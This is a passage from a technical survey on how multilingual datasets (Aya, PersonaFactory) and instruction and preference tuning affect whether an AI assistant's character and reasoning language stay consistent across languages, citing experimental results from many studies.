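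Singh and colleagues left the level of formality to each volunteer and the norms of their community. They told volunteers who were unsure to imagine the "voice" they would expect a language model to have. Aya therefore contains many people's ideas of how an AI assistant talks, but those people were not representative of speakers in general. More than two-thirds of registered users were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men.

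The project chose to let formality vary between languages, but it made no such choice about frankness. If the one Sindhi volunteer happened to be blunt and the Tamil volunteers were mostly gentle, a model could learn to be blunt in Sindhi and gentle in Tamil without anyone intending it.

Answer length is a measurable habit in the data, and it varies widely by language. In Japanese, answers are on average 31% shorter than the requests. In Urdu they are more than 13 times as long as the requests, and in Yoruba about 26 times. Some of this variation reflects the kind of request, since a request that includes a long passage to summarise will be longer than its answer. The project's incentives also played a part. Halfway through, it introduced a score that rewarded edits, along with advice to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and answers became clearly longer. A model trained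 on this data might become talkative in Yoruba and brief in Japanese. Singh and colleagues expect longer answers from models trained on Aya, but they didn't test whether length would differ between languages.

A developer could still have volunteers write in their own languages and ask for one character. It would have to give every volunteer a short description of the assistant, with examples of a frank answer and a kind refusal, and let them decide how that assistant would talk in their language. Companies do roughly this when they write guidelines for paid annotators. With only one or two writers in a language, though, it would be hard to tell whether an unusual answer came from the language or the person.

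### The larger collection and the Aya models

The project released 513 million examples in 114 languages as the Aya Collection. About one in 2,500 of them comes from the Aya Dataset, which volunteers contributed. The rest come from templates and machine translation.

A template turns an ordinary dataset into instructions. To use a set of Telugu recipes, for instance, a volunteer could write "How do I make this dish?" once in Telugu, and a program would combine it with each dish and recipe. The Aya project did this with 44 datasets. Fluent speakers wrote the templates but not the answers, some of which are very short. In AfriQA, a set of questions mostly in African languages, the average answer is 15 characters long, which is too short to convey much tone.

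For the translated part, the project used NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, to translate 19 datasets into 101 languages. NLLB works on single sentences and tends to stop early when given a whole paragraph, so the project split each text into sentences, translated them separately and rejoined them. This is a sensible fix, but it leaves the system no way to keep the same form of address from one sentence to the next.

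The project's first model, Aya 101, came out in February 2024. It covers 101 languages, over 50 of them previously underserved, according to Cohere Labs' *Aya*, the project's web page. Besides the volunteers' examples, *Aya Model* (2024) lists 18.9 million training examples in 51 languages from the templated part of the collection alone. That is more than 90 times the size of the human-written dataset, although a developer can show a model some examples more often than others. Aya 101 could have learned its manner in a given language from volunteers, templates or translated English.

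The next models covered fewer languages. Aya 23, also from 2024, covers 23, and *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) used it to study preference training. Aya Expanse followed later that year. The 2026 Tiny Aya models cover more languages again. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-global* describes a model with 3.35 billion parameters, small by current standards, that supports more than 70 languages. It has three regional variants, Fire, Earth and Water. Splitting a model by region may help each language, but it also gives the assistant several sets of weights, which creates more chances for its character to become inconsistent.

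Another version is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker* says that the model's training data pairs 44 languages, plus English, with reasoning in English. If the model decides in English what advice to give and then only translates it into Korean, its priorities might differ less between languages. But Won and Hu's models gave less confrontational advice even when only the question was in another language, so English reasoning may not be enough. This would be easy to test by giving the model the same dilemmas.

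### Native and translated data in a controlled comparison

The Aya Dataset made it possible to test whether natively written instruction data works better than translated data. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran this test in Spanish, Russian and Chinese in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*. Their native data was Aya's training set for each language, with 3,854 examples in Spanish, 423 in Russian and 3,944 in Chinese. For the translated data, they took the same number of English Aya examples for each language and translated them once with Google Translate and once with Command R, a Cohere language model. They then trained eight pretrained models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one language and one kind of data at a time.

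The table shows the results for one of the eight, Qwen1.5-7B. Scores run from 0 to 100, except in the last row, which adds up GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of 50 answers, each from 1 to 5 points, for a maximum of 250.

| Test | Origin of the test | Native data | Translated by Command R | Translated by Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU, exam questions on Chinese subjects | Chinese | 72.3 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
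| TyDi QA, questions about an article | Russian | 37.0 | 34.2 | 27.2 |
| MMLU, exam questions | translated from English | 50.2 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | translated from English | 40.9 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| XQuAD, finding an answer in a text | translated from English | 34.9 | 24.9 | 22.0 |
| Open questions, free answers | translated from English | 187.5 | 137.2 | 132.7 |

Translated data looks good enough on MMLU and MGSM but not on CMMLU, partly because of what the questions cover. Exams that come from English test subjects that English-speaking examiners care about, and training examples translated from English suit them well. CMMLU includes questions on Chinese culture, which translated examples rarely cover. A developer who tests translated data only on exams that also come from English won't see what the data leaves out.

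The task format also seems to matter. XQuAD and the open questions are translations too, yet they show the largest gaps in the table. In both, the model has to write its answer, whereas in MMLU it only chooses an option. Chen and colleagues also found that on these writing tasks, native data helped most where the model was already doing well.

On translated open-ended questions, native data had a large advantage with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, about one point per answer on a five-point scale. With Command R+ as the judge, the advantage was slight and appeared only in larger models. On questions that speakers had originally written in Spanish, Russian or Chinese, native data had no clear advantage with either judge. One would expect the opposite if native tests were simply better at showing the value of native data. This part of the study supports few firm conclusions, because it used 50 questions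 per language and the judges disagreed.

Chen and colleagues matched the translated and natively written data by number of examples, but not by topic, length or writer. Of the 130 people who contributed to Aya's English part, 95 had English as a second language. The "translated" examples were therefore often translations of English by non-native writers, and some of the difference in scores may come from the writers rather than from translation.

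### Missing topics and bad wording

Translated data can fail because it lacks local topics or because its wording is poor. Chen and colleagues tried to separate these two causes by translating the native Russian and Chinese examples into English and back. The resulting examples keep the local topics but have been translated twice, so their wording should be worse than that of examples translated once from English.

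All five models scored higher on CMMLU when trained on Chinese data that had been translated into another language and back than when trained on data translated from English. With Google Translate, Qwen1.5-7B scored 70.5 with the back-translated data and 67.6 with the data from English. Results on the Russian test were mixed. Chen and colleagues conclude that missing local knowledge may do more harm than translation errors.

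Their own results suggest some caution, because the round trip also lowered the score. The same model scored 72.3 with the untouched Chinese data. With Command R as the translator, it scored 68.9 with the round-trip data and 68.4 with examples translated from English. For this model and translator, bad wording accounts for nearly all of the loss.

The conclusion is weaker still for character. A multiple-choice exam doesn't test tone, so stiff wording and wrong forms of address, which a user would notice at once, can lower the score only indirectly. Translation errors may therefore harm an assistant's persona more than missing topics do, even if missing topics do more harm to its knowledge. The open questions come closest to testing this, but each answer gets a single mark from 1 to 5 that combines correctness, fluency and manner, so a curt, correct answer and a friendly, vague one might score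 the same.

Chen and colleagues also looked for ways to use translated data without losing performance. One was a learning rate a hundred times lower, so that each training step changes the model less. For Qwen1.5-7B this almost removed the gap on CMMLU, with scores of 72.0 for native data and 71.9 for both translations. On XQuAD the three scores also came close together, but at about 30, well below the 34.9 that native data had reached with the normal rate. The lower rate seems to protect the model from flaws in the training examples partly because the model learns less from them. That may be fine for a developer who only wants the model to follow instructions, but it is less useful for giving the model a particular manner.

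Another way is to train against the foreign style directly. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* used original Chinese essays and answers as the preferred texts in DPO pairs, and generated texts with a similar meaning but a different style as the rejected ones. The researchers discarded pairs that differed too much in content or were too alike in wording. Since both texts in a pair have nearly the same meaning, the model can learn mostly style from them. The goal was to make the model's writing more natural, but a developer could make pairs for character in the same way. For example, a pair could contain two Hindi reviews that name the same flaw, one in the intended tone and the other in a stiff or flattering one.

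### Regenerating the answer for the user

Newer methods use a language model to rewrite whole conversations instead of translating them literally. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) released about 1.24 million such conversations in 85 languages. The paper uses "persona" mainly for the simulated user, so "profile" is clearer here. Each of its 743,010 user profiles has a background, such as age, occupation and native language, and a writing style, including punctuation and typical typing errors.

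The process starts from existing conversations, more than half of which are real chats. To move one into another language, a model translates the user's message literally, then rewrites it as the person in the profile would have typed it, keeping the request the same. A model that is given the profile then writes a new answer. The stored training example contains only the conversation, so a model trained on it must learn to adapt to the user from the messages alone.

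Doan and colleagues tested the data by training an 8-billion-parameter model, Apertus-v1.5-8B, on four versions of the same conversations, all in their original language. One version was unchanged, one had new answers, one had rewritten user messages, and one had both. On tests of ability, the model trained on the version with both changes did about as well as the one trained on the originals, except that it did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the messages came from real users, judges preferred its answers at equal length. Rewriting only the user messages made the model worse at following instructions, so the new answers were essential.

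In a separate test with conversations in other languages, the PersonaFactory data gave the largest gain in following instructions across languages. The loss in mathematics occurred in the first test, so it isn't evidence that improving multilingual answers makes mathematics worse. The gain fits with Chen and colleagues' findings on writing tasks, where the quality of the answers in the data seems to matter most. But an assistant can get better at following instructions, such as keeping to a requested length or format, while its warmth and frankness stay as uneven across languages as before.

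It could even make a persona gap wider. Doan and colleagues found that their model adapts its style more closely to the user, which was their aim. How far this goes matters for an assistant that should keep its character. Replying briefly to someone who writes briefly changes only its register. But if the model that writes the new answers praises Hindi-speaking users more than Russian-speaking ones, the training data will contain that difference, and the trained model will probably learn it. The checks that Doan and colleagues ran on the conversations would not catch this, since they looked for problems such as the wrong language, invented experiences and failure to address the request. People have also checked little of the output so far, with eleven raters covering nine languages and only one rater for most of them.

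A developer could use the same process to give an assistant a single persona. In a pilot, Doan and colleagues wrote 12 descriptions of the assistant itself, covering traits such as warmth, certainty and use of emoji, and regenerated the answers in 234,723 conversations, showing the model one of them each time. They matched a description to each user because they wanted variety. For a single persona, the developer would use the same description for every user and language.

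## How a small share of multilingual examples goes a long way

Regenerating answers in dozens of languages takes a lot of computing and checking, and it may not be necessary. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found that mixing about 40 examples in other languages into several thousand English ones made a model clearly better at following instructions in those languages. If character transfers between languages as easily as instruction-following does, a developer could train it in English and add only a handful of examples in each other language.

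1. The model stores the persona in a form that its languages share.
2. A few examples are enough to extend instruction following from English to other languages.
3. What holds for instruction following also holds for character.

If all three premises are true, English character training plus a few multilingual examples should be enough. Testing the first premise requires looking inside the model. The study of Qwen3-32B did this and found that the model's assistant directions were related but not identical across languages. Testing the third requires training a trait in one language and measuring it in another. Researchers have tested the second premise much more than the other two, but their tests measure the quality or correctness of the answers rather than the character they show.

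### Forty examples in eleven languages

Shaham and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages. Their training set had 4,640 English requests with answers, such as "How to keep a dog hydrated?" They used Google Translate to translate all of it into 11 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish and Swahili. This let them change the language of an example without changing its content.

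For each language, the researchers first trained a reference model on the whole set in that language alone. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, then compared the reference model's answers to 617 new instructions with those of the model under test, judging each pair once in each order. The model under test scored 1 if its answer won both times, 0.5 if the decision was split and 0 if it lost. The final score is the average as a percentage, so 50 means that the two models did equally well. A score of 30 could mean that the model under test won 30% of the comparisons and lost the rest, or that it tied on 60% and lost the rest.

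The smallest mixture replaced about 46 examples, 1% of the English set, with examples split evenly over all 12 languages. That gave about 40 examples outside English, or three or four per language. The Finnish reference model had learned from over a thousand times as much Finnish. Even so, this first 1% greatly improved results in the other languages. A model trained on equal amounts of all 12 languages did about as well as that language's reference model, or better, in 8 of them, with a twelfth as many examples in each. But answers in English got worse as the English share shrank.

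The 40 examples built on an ability the model already largely had. Models tuned in only one language could also follow instructions in the others. English was the most useful language to train on, with Italian and Spanish close behind. Hindi was the least useful, but the model tuned only on Hindi still scored above 30 in 9 of the other 11 languages.

Shaham and colleagues compared the judge's choices with those of native speakers in four languages. Agreement ranged from 75% in Hebrew to 79.5% in English, somewhat lower than the speakers' agreement with each other. The judge's instructions were simply "Choose your preferred answer, which can be subjective", so the score reflects manner, accuracy and fluency together, as do the ratings of open answers in Chen and colleagues' study.

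The scoring also doesn't measure whether a model's character changes between languages, because it only compares two models in the same language. Suppose the mixed model and the Hindi reference model are equally good in Hindi, and both praise weak business plans. The mixed model would still score 50 in Hindi, even if it criticises the same plans sharply in English. A model could therefore score 50 in every language and still have a large persona gap.

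### Languages with no examples at all

Scores also improved in languages that had no examples in the training set. Shaham and colleagues repeated the experiment with only English, Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili in the training set. At 1%, each of the five languages other than English had seven or eight examples. Scores rose in those five and also in Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi, Spanish and Chinese, which the model had seen only in pretraining.

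The researchers then varied the number of languages while keeping the total number of examples fixed. The average score in languages outside the training set rose with each added language up to four, where it reached almost 50, and then levelled off. At that point, a model tuned on no Czech examples answered in Czech nearly as well as a model tuned entirely on Czech. They tried three different orders for adding the languages, so the pattern doesn't depend on one particular combination.

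Shaham and colleagues found that the closeness of two languages did not reliably predict how much training on one helped the other. They trained a model on each of seven Slavic languages and tested it on the other six. Russian and Serbian both use the Cyrillic script, but training on Croatian or Czech helped Russian more than training on Serbian did. Slovak helped Czech less than the other languages did, even though speakers of the two can largely understand each other. The amount of pretraining text in a language was also only weakly correlated with how much training on it helped other languages (0.22 with English left out).

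This is useful for a developer who has good Spanish writers but no Estonian ones. But all seven languages in the similarity test belong to one family, so the test can't show whether Polish examples would help Czech more than Chinese examples would. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) covers 25 to 400 languages, but it concerns pretraining. It found that English helped languages from many families, and that a major language from the same family did not consistently help more.

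### Models pretrained mostly on English

*Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich, 2023) had reported a similar result a few weeks earlier for models with very little pretraining in languages other than English, so the effect may not depend on PaLM 2's multilingual pretraining. The main model in the paper was Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining text was about 90% English, 0.17% German and 0.01% Slovenian.

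One study kept its training set at 3,200 conversations, in which crowdworkers played both the user and the assistant. It first replaced 200 of the English conversations with Spanish ones, then another 200 with Russian ones, and so on up to six languages. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the model's answers to 300 translated prompts for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Ratings rose a lot with the first added language. By the third training language they had levelled off, and languages in the mixture did no better than those left out.

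The variety of languages mattered more than the number of examples. Ratings rose as Kew and colleagues spread the same total of 400 non-English conversations over more languages. Adding more conversations in the same languages helped less. It made no significant difference whether people had written the non-English conversations or GPT-3.5-Turbo had translated them. Chen and colleagues, however, found that models trained on native data did better on several tests. This may be because their models learned only from data in the target language, whereas most of Kew and colleagues' examples were English in both conditions.

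Part of the gain came from the model learning to reply in the right language. After English-only tuning, Llama 2 often replied to German requests in English, and Kew and colleagues automatically gave the lowest rating to any answer in the wrong language. Learning to reply in German may account for much of the jump, and it is little evidence of a change in the model's tone or priorities. On multiple-choice tests of common sense and inference, where the model doesn't have to choose a language, multilingual examples didn't consistently improve scores.

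Shaham and colleagues inspected 240 answers from PaLM 2 models tuned in a single other language, and 239 were in the language of the request. The few multilingual examples must therefore have improved something other than the choice of language, though the scores don't show what.

### Why a few examples can be enough

Kew and colleagues explain their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to this hypothesis, a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and instruction tuning mainly teaches it which of its many ways of writing to use. A model pretrained on plenty of Finnish can already explain in Finnish how to repair a bicycle. It only has to learn to answer a request with an explanation rather than, say, more questions of the same kind. If the model represents requests and explanations in much the same way in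 all its languages, English examples can teach it to do this in Finnish too.

English examples alone fit two rules, "answer helpfully in English" and "answer helpfully in the user's language". A Spanish request with a Spanish answer fits only the second. A few such examples may be enough to teach the model the second rule, and since that rule also covers Finnish, the model doesn't need Finnish examples to apply it there. This would also explain the levelling off, because further languages add little once the model has learned the rule.

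A persona involves many more choices than which language to use. All 40 examples demonstrate that choice, but perhaps only two or three show how to criticise someone's work. With four examples in Hindi, a developer can't demonstrate all of frank criticism, kind refusals, suitable warnings and the right level of formality. Most of these would have to carry over from English.

Some direct evidence suggests that models share representations across languages. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning, cites work that traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found circuits common to several languages working alongside circuits specific to one. The cited work also found that English often dominated when languages competed.

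If tuning only brings out what a model learned in pretraining, it should fail in languages with very little pretraining text. The model would lack the words and idioms for a good answer, and the little Icelandic it had seen would be only loosely connected to what it knows from English. This happened with Llama 2, whose answers in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic stayed poor no matter how many languages Kew and colleagues added to the tuning data. Most of these answers were nonsense, although they looked convincing at first and passed an automatic language check.

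After the same tuning, Llama 3 8B did much better than Llama 2 in Greek and Hindi, though still badly in Icelandic. Llama 3 was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text), compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. Meta hasn't published the exact language mix, but Llama 3's pretraining data probably included far more Greek and Hindi. More pretraining apparently improved performance in these two languages when adding more languages to the tuning data could not. Shaham and colleagues didn't have this problem because they chose all their languages from the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining data.

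Where pretraining is as thin as Llama 2's was in Icelandic, the second premise fails before the question of character even comes up.

### Tests on newer models

PaLM 2 and Llama 2 are several generations old, but studies from 2026 mostly find the same pattern. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, in 220 runs, either to solve school mathematics problems or to call software tools. Adding one other language to the English training data improved results in languages outside the training set in 74% of comparisons, and improved results in English in 75%.

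However, these runs don't test a small share. Dhaliwal and colleagues gave each language a full translated copy of the data, so training on two languages meant twice as many examples. Their results better show which languages a developer can leave out. Spanish and Japanese each did at least as well when the model trained on nine other languages as when it trained on English and the language itself. For low-resource languages, leaving the language out was harmless in only 62.5% of cases. Dhaliwal and colleagues therefore recommend collecting at least some data in low-resource languages that differ greatly from the others.

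Asano, Baek and Yamasaki (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual Transfer*, trained Gemma-2-2B on a fixed total of 200,000 examples in English plus one, two or three of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Average accuracy on a reading test in all four languages was about 74–76% with two training languages and 73.5% with four. Korean accuracy was 70.6% when Korean was in the training data and 69.4% when Japanese replaced it. Both results fit the idea that adding more languages soon stops helping. But Asano and colleagues didn't train a model on English alone, so their results don't show how much the first added language contributed.

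*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on a few examples. It studied decision models, which choose among fixed options, for example to judge whether a request is harmful, and give a probability for each option. All 25 models were less accurate in each of 13 other languages than in English, with an average loss of 7.8 points in Tamil. In the team's own 81 training runs, a few thousand examples in the target language reduced the large losses but didn't remove them, and examples beyond the first 2,000 helped less and less. Those few thousand examples are hundreds of times as many as the 40-example recipe would provide in Tamil.

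The pretrained model seems to set much of the limit. Of the 25 models, the eight built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. The limit isn't always fixed, since Qwen3.5 was also weak in Tamil before tuning, but the two published models built on it were not. *Multi-SFT* (2026) also suggests that pretraining matters, in this case for European languages. Training on its multilingual instruction data most helped EuroLLM, whose pretraining had focused on those languages.

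Many studies may also make other languages look easier than they are because they use machine-translated tests. Du and colleagues had models answer the same test questions translated by a person and by a language model, and accuracy was higher on the language model's version in all 23 comparisons. Shaham and colleagues tested their models on machine-translated requests, as did Kew and colleagues, who noticed that their translations contained literal renderings, such as a word-for-word Hindi version of "bullet points", and mostly used formal and masculine forms. A Hindi speaker typing casually might get worse answers than these tests suggest, or answers in a different tone.

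The second premise holds for languages well covered in pretraining, where a few examples in a few languages greatly improve how a model follows instructions. It fails for languages with little pretraining data, and even the good results measure general quality or correct answers rather than character.

### The language a model reasons in

Reasoning models often write out their thinking in English, whatever language the user writes in. Their choice of language is more a habit than a skill, and in that way it is closer to character than accuracy is. We can use it to study how well a trained habit spreads to other languages and whether it lasts, though not to learn about warmth or honesty.

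The habit of reasoning in the user's language also spreads to languages without such training, but it seems to need more training languages than instruction following does. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Cohere model to reason in the user's language, using English and one, two or ten other languages. On mathematics problems in languages with no such training, the model reasoned in the language of the problem 14% of the time with one added language, 35% with two and 60% with ten.

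Ordinary multilingual examples without reasoning helped even more. When they made up 10% of the training data, the model reasoned in the language of the problem 89% of the time, up from 46% without them, and accuracy rose from 49% to 67%. But 10% of this training mix is far more than 40 examples, and these examples included the test languages, which were missing only from the reasoning data. Mofakhami and colleagues also found that too many of these examples did harm, because at about 40% the model began to skip its reasoning altogether.

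Later training can undo such a habit. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* studies reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward does not depend on the language of the reasoning.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B Instruct in this way on school mathematics problems translated into Ukrainian. The share of Ukrainian words in its solutions to the test problems fell from about 83% to 0.3%, with almost all the rest in English, while accuracy rose from about 54% to 71%. The model probably shifted to English because some of its attempts during training switched to English by chance, and these succeeded more often because it reasons better in English. Each success made later attempts more likely to use English.

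The drift depended on the language and the difficulty of the problems. The same model kept to Chinese and Japanese when it trained on problems in those languages. Qwen-2.5-1.5B kept to Korean on easy problems, with 94% of its words in Korean, but that share fell to 14.5% when the researchers added harder problems.

They also tried to prevent the drift by mixing languages in the training data, citing the earlier work on instruction tuning. The table shows the Llama model's results on the Ukrainian test problems after training on different mixtures.

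| Languages of the training problems | Correct answers | Ukrainian words | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 70.9% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| Ukrainian and Korean | 72.1% | 0.0% | 98.7% |
| Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English | 63.5% | 79.6% | 19.0% |

Adding a second language did nothing to stop the drift, even though it made up much more than a small share of the data. The four-language mixture largely prevented the drift, but accuracy was about seven points lower. An extra reward for staying in Ukrainian also kept the reasoning in Ukrainian, but accuracy again improved less.

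The study didn't measure character, and an assistant that reasons in English might still answer in Ukrainian with the intended tone. But a reward for correct answers preserves neither the tone nor the choice of language. If curt answers happened to be correct more often in Ukrainian, that reward would make the assistant curt in Ukrainian. A developer who shapes the persona with a few multilingual examples and then trains the model on mathematics or programming would have to measure the persona in each language again.

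## Does preference training in a few languages carry over to others?

Preference training can shape an assistant's manner directly because it can favour one of two correct answers over the other, whereas a reward for correctness scores both the same. If the effects of preference training also spread between languages, a developer would need careful comparisons in only a few languages.

Most later work on this question builds on *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, which researchers at Cohere For AI published in July 2024. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older route through a reward model.) They started from Aya 23 8B, which Cohere had pretrained and instruction-tuned in 23 languages but had not given any preference training. They then trained copies of it on four sets of prompts:

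- 50,000 prompts in English
- 50,000 prompts in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, with 10,000 in each
- 50,000 prompts in all 23 languages, with about 2,200 in each
- 230,000 prompts in all 23 languages, with 10,000 in each

### Building the answer pairs

The researchers took English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and machine-translated them into the other 22 languages. Two Cohere models supplied the answers. For a Turkish prompt, for example, Command, which is good mainly at English, answered the English original, and the researchers translated its answer into Turkish. Command R+, which Cohere had trained for many languages, answered the Turkish prompt directly in Turkish. A Cohere reward model chose the better answer.

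It rejected the translated answer 91% of the time. The researchers wanted this, because a model that learns from such pairs should learn to avoid translationese. But the two answers come from different models, and Command R+ may often have given the more useful answer as well as the more natural one. Unlike the Chinese pairs in the "English accent" study, these pairs therefore don't isolate style, and the researchers did not measure how translated the trained model's answers sounded. The pairs probably discourage translationese, but it is unclear how much. English pairs can't teach a model to avoid translationese, since neither answer is a translation.

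### How RLOO works

The study compared DPO with RLOO ("REINFORCE leave-one-out"). DPO is an offline method that learns from stored pairs, while RLOO is an online method in which the model writes new answers during training and learns from their scores.

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. In this study it wrote two.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the training program subtracts a penalty if the model has moved far from its starting version.
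3. For each answer, the program averages the scores of the other answers. This average, the baseline, estimates how well the model usually does on this prompt.
4. The program subtracts the baseline from the answer's own score. If the result is positive, training makes the answer more probable, and if it is negative, less probable.

In symbols, the model's weights move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(y_i,x)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(y_j,x)\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

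Here $k$ is the number of answers, $R(y_i,x)$ is the score of answer $y_i$ to prompt $x$ after the penalty, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the change in the weights that would make $y_i$ more probable. Suppose two Turkish answers score 3 and 1. The first gets 3 − 1 = 2 and the second gets 1 − 3 = −2, so training pushes the first answer's probability up and the second's down with equal strength. Scores of 8 and 6 would give the same result. This is useful with many languages, because training can still favor the better Turkish answer even if the reward model gives all Turkish answers low scores.

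RLOO uses the prompts but not the stored answers. Whatever it achieves, it does not learn from Command's translated answers.

### Results in languages without preference data

GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model with the original Aya 23 on 200 prompts per language. It could choose a tie, so a model with a win rate below 50% can still improve on the original if it wins more often than it loses. The table gives wins and losses in percent.

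| Training prompts | Method | All 23 languages: wins / losses | Languages without preference data: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 | DPO | 43.3 / 40.6 | 42.9 / 40.9 |
| English, 50,000 | RLOO | 46.4 / 38.9 | 46.3 / 39.3 |
| Five languages, 50,000 | DPO | 43.8 / 39.1 | 43.3 / 39.5 |
| Five languages, 50,000 | RLOO | 54.4 / 35.8 | 54.9 / 35.5 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | DPO | 47.0 / 37.1 | – |
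| 23 languages, 50,000 | RLOO | 54.0 / 38.0 | – |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | DPO | 50.2 / 39.0 | – |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | RLOO | 53.4 / 37.0 | – |

The study's main win rate, 54.4%, comes from RLOO with preference data in five languages. In the 18 languages without any preference data, this model won 54.9% of comparisons. Training on English preference data alone also helped the other languages, but much less. With RLOO, adding data in the remaining 18 languages brought no further gain on these prompts, much as Shaham and colleagues found for instruction tuning. It did raise the win rate for summarising news articles, from 65.1% to 70.7%.

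With RLOO, the model won 53.0% of English comparisons after training on 23 languages, compared with 47.5% after training on English alone, although the multilingual mixture contained only about 2,200 English prompts. With DPO and the same amounts of data, training on 23 languages instead of English alone lowered the English win rate from 52.0% to 44.5%.

Aya 23 had already learned all of these languages in pretraining and instruction tuning and lacked only preference data in them, so the results don't cover languages that the model barely knows. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) suggests that transfer to such languages is weaker. The study used GRPO, a close relative of RLOO, to train models in eleven languages separately. Most of the improvement carried over to other languages, and Bengali was the best training language for Chinese in two Qwen3 models. But Swahili and Telugu benefited less from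 training in other languages and more from data of their own.

Online training may not be necessary. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had EuroLLM-9B write 64 answers to each prompt before training began. They scored the answers with a reward model, then used DPO to train on pairs of the best answer and a clearly worse one. An online version did no better. This result is compatible with Cohere's if the benefit depends on the model learning from its own answers. Cohere's DPO pairs came from other models, and Zhang and colleagues also found that using answers from another model reduced the benefit.

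Transfer to new languages was small in this study. After training on seven European languages, EuroLLM-9B gained 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish on tests of comprehension, knowledge and grammar. Instruction tuning on translated answers lowered the scores in these three languages by 5 to 8 points.

### Using English as the anchor

Several later methods assume that a developer has some prompts in the target language and use the model's stronger English to get more out of them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, took 3,000 examples from UltraFeedback, an English preference dataset, and had gpt-5-chat translate them into each of five languages. Each prompt then has four answers, a preferred and a rejected one in both languages. For a Swahili prompt, the model learns to rank them in this order:

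1. the preferred answer in Swahili
2. the preferred answer in English
3. the rejected answer in Swahili
4. the rejected answer in English

Four answers make six pairs, and the loss applies DPO's comparison to all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\sum_{y_i\succ y_j}\Delta_{ij}\big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_i)-s(y_j)]\big)\big]$$

As in the DPO loss, $s(y)$ measures how far training has shifted an answer's log-probability. The sum runs over every pair in which $y_i$ should rank above $y_j$. The weight $\Delta_{ij}$ depends on how far apart the two answers should be and on where the model currently ranks them. When Lee and colleagues gave all pairs equal weight, the model tended to switch to English. They also added a term that rewards the model for giving the best answer a higher probability, as Meta had done with Llama 3.

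The table shows how often Llama 3 8B beat its own instruction-tuned version, after correcting for answer length. Ordinary DPO used the same English and translated pairs.

| Language | Ordinary DPO | Ranking four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.2% | 62.5% |
| Indonesian | 59.2% | 68.0% |
| Korean | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| Swahili | 46.2% | 61.8% |
| Bengali | 34.8% | 53.9% |

Ordinary DPO made the model worse in Swahili and Bengali. The ranking prevented this but couldn't make up for weak pretraining, and Llama 2's win rate was still only 44.1% in Swahili and 37.5% in Bengali. The judge was gpt-5-chat, which had also translated the training pairs, so some of the gain may reflect a bias toward its own wording.

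*LaCoMSA* (Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen, 2026) builds preference pairs without human labels or a separate reward model. It relies on earlier findings that a model's middle layers represent meaning similarly across languages. For example, the model writes ten answers to a Russian prompt and ten to the same prompt in English. Each Russian answer's score is its average cosine similarity to the English answers, computed from middle-layer activations. The method then pairs higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones for DPO.

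Used alone, this score favored answers in English, because they resemble other English answers more than Russian ones do. After two rounds of training, the model replied in Russian to only about 0.1% of Russian prompts. Tran and colleagues fixed this by also comparing each answer's last-layer activations with those typical of Russian and English text, and lowering the score when they were closer to English.

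With this correction, the share of answers in the right language rose from 80.6% to 90.8% on average over English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. The win rate against GPT-4-Turbo's answers, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 12.3% to 19.1%. Replying in the right language surely explains some of this gain, but it can't explain all of it, since the win rate also rose in English, from 17.2% to 22.8%. All five languages have plenty of text on the web, so the result is weak evidence about languages with much less, such as Swahili.

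Both methods might narrow a persona gap. If the middle layers represent an answer's frankness as well as its topic, rewarding similarity to English should bring Russian answers closer to English ones in frankness. But the model would move towards its English persona, including its faults. Tran and colleagues warn that similarity in the middle layers may not capture meanings that depend on culture.

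### Learning from a hundred examples

A developer might be able to pay for only a hundred good comparisons in Romanian. Ordinary training on several languages looks for weights that already work well in all of them. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* instead looks for weights that a little further training can easily adapt to a new language. Its loss is

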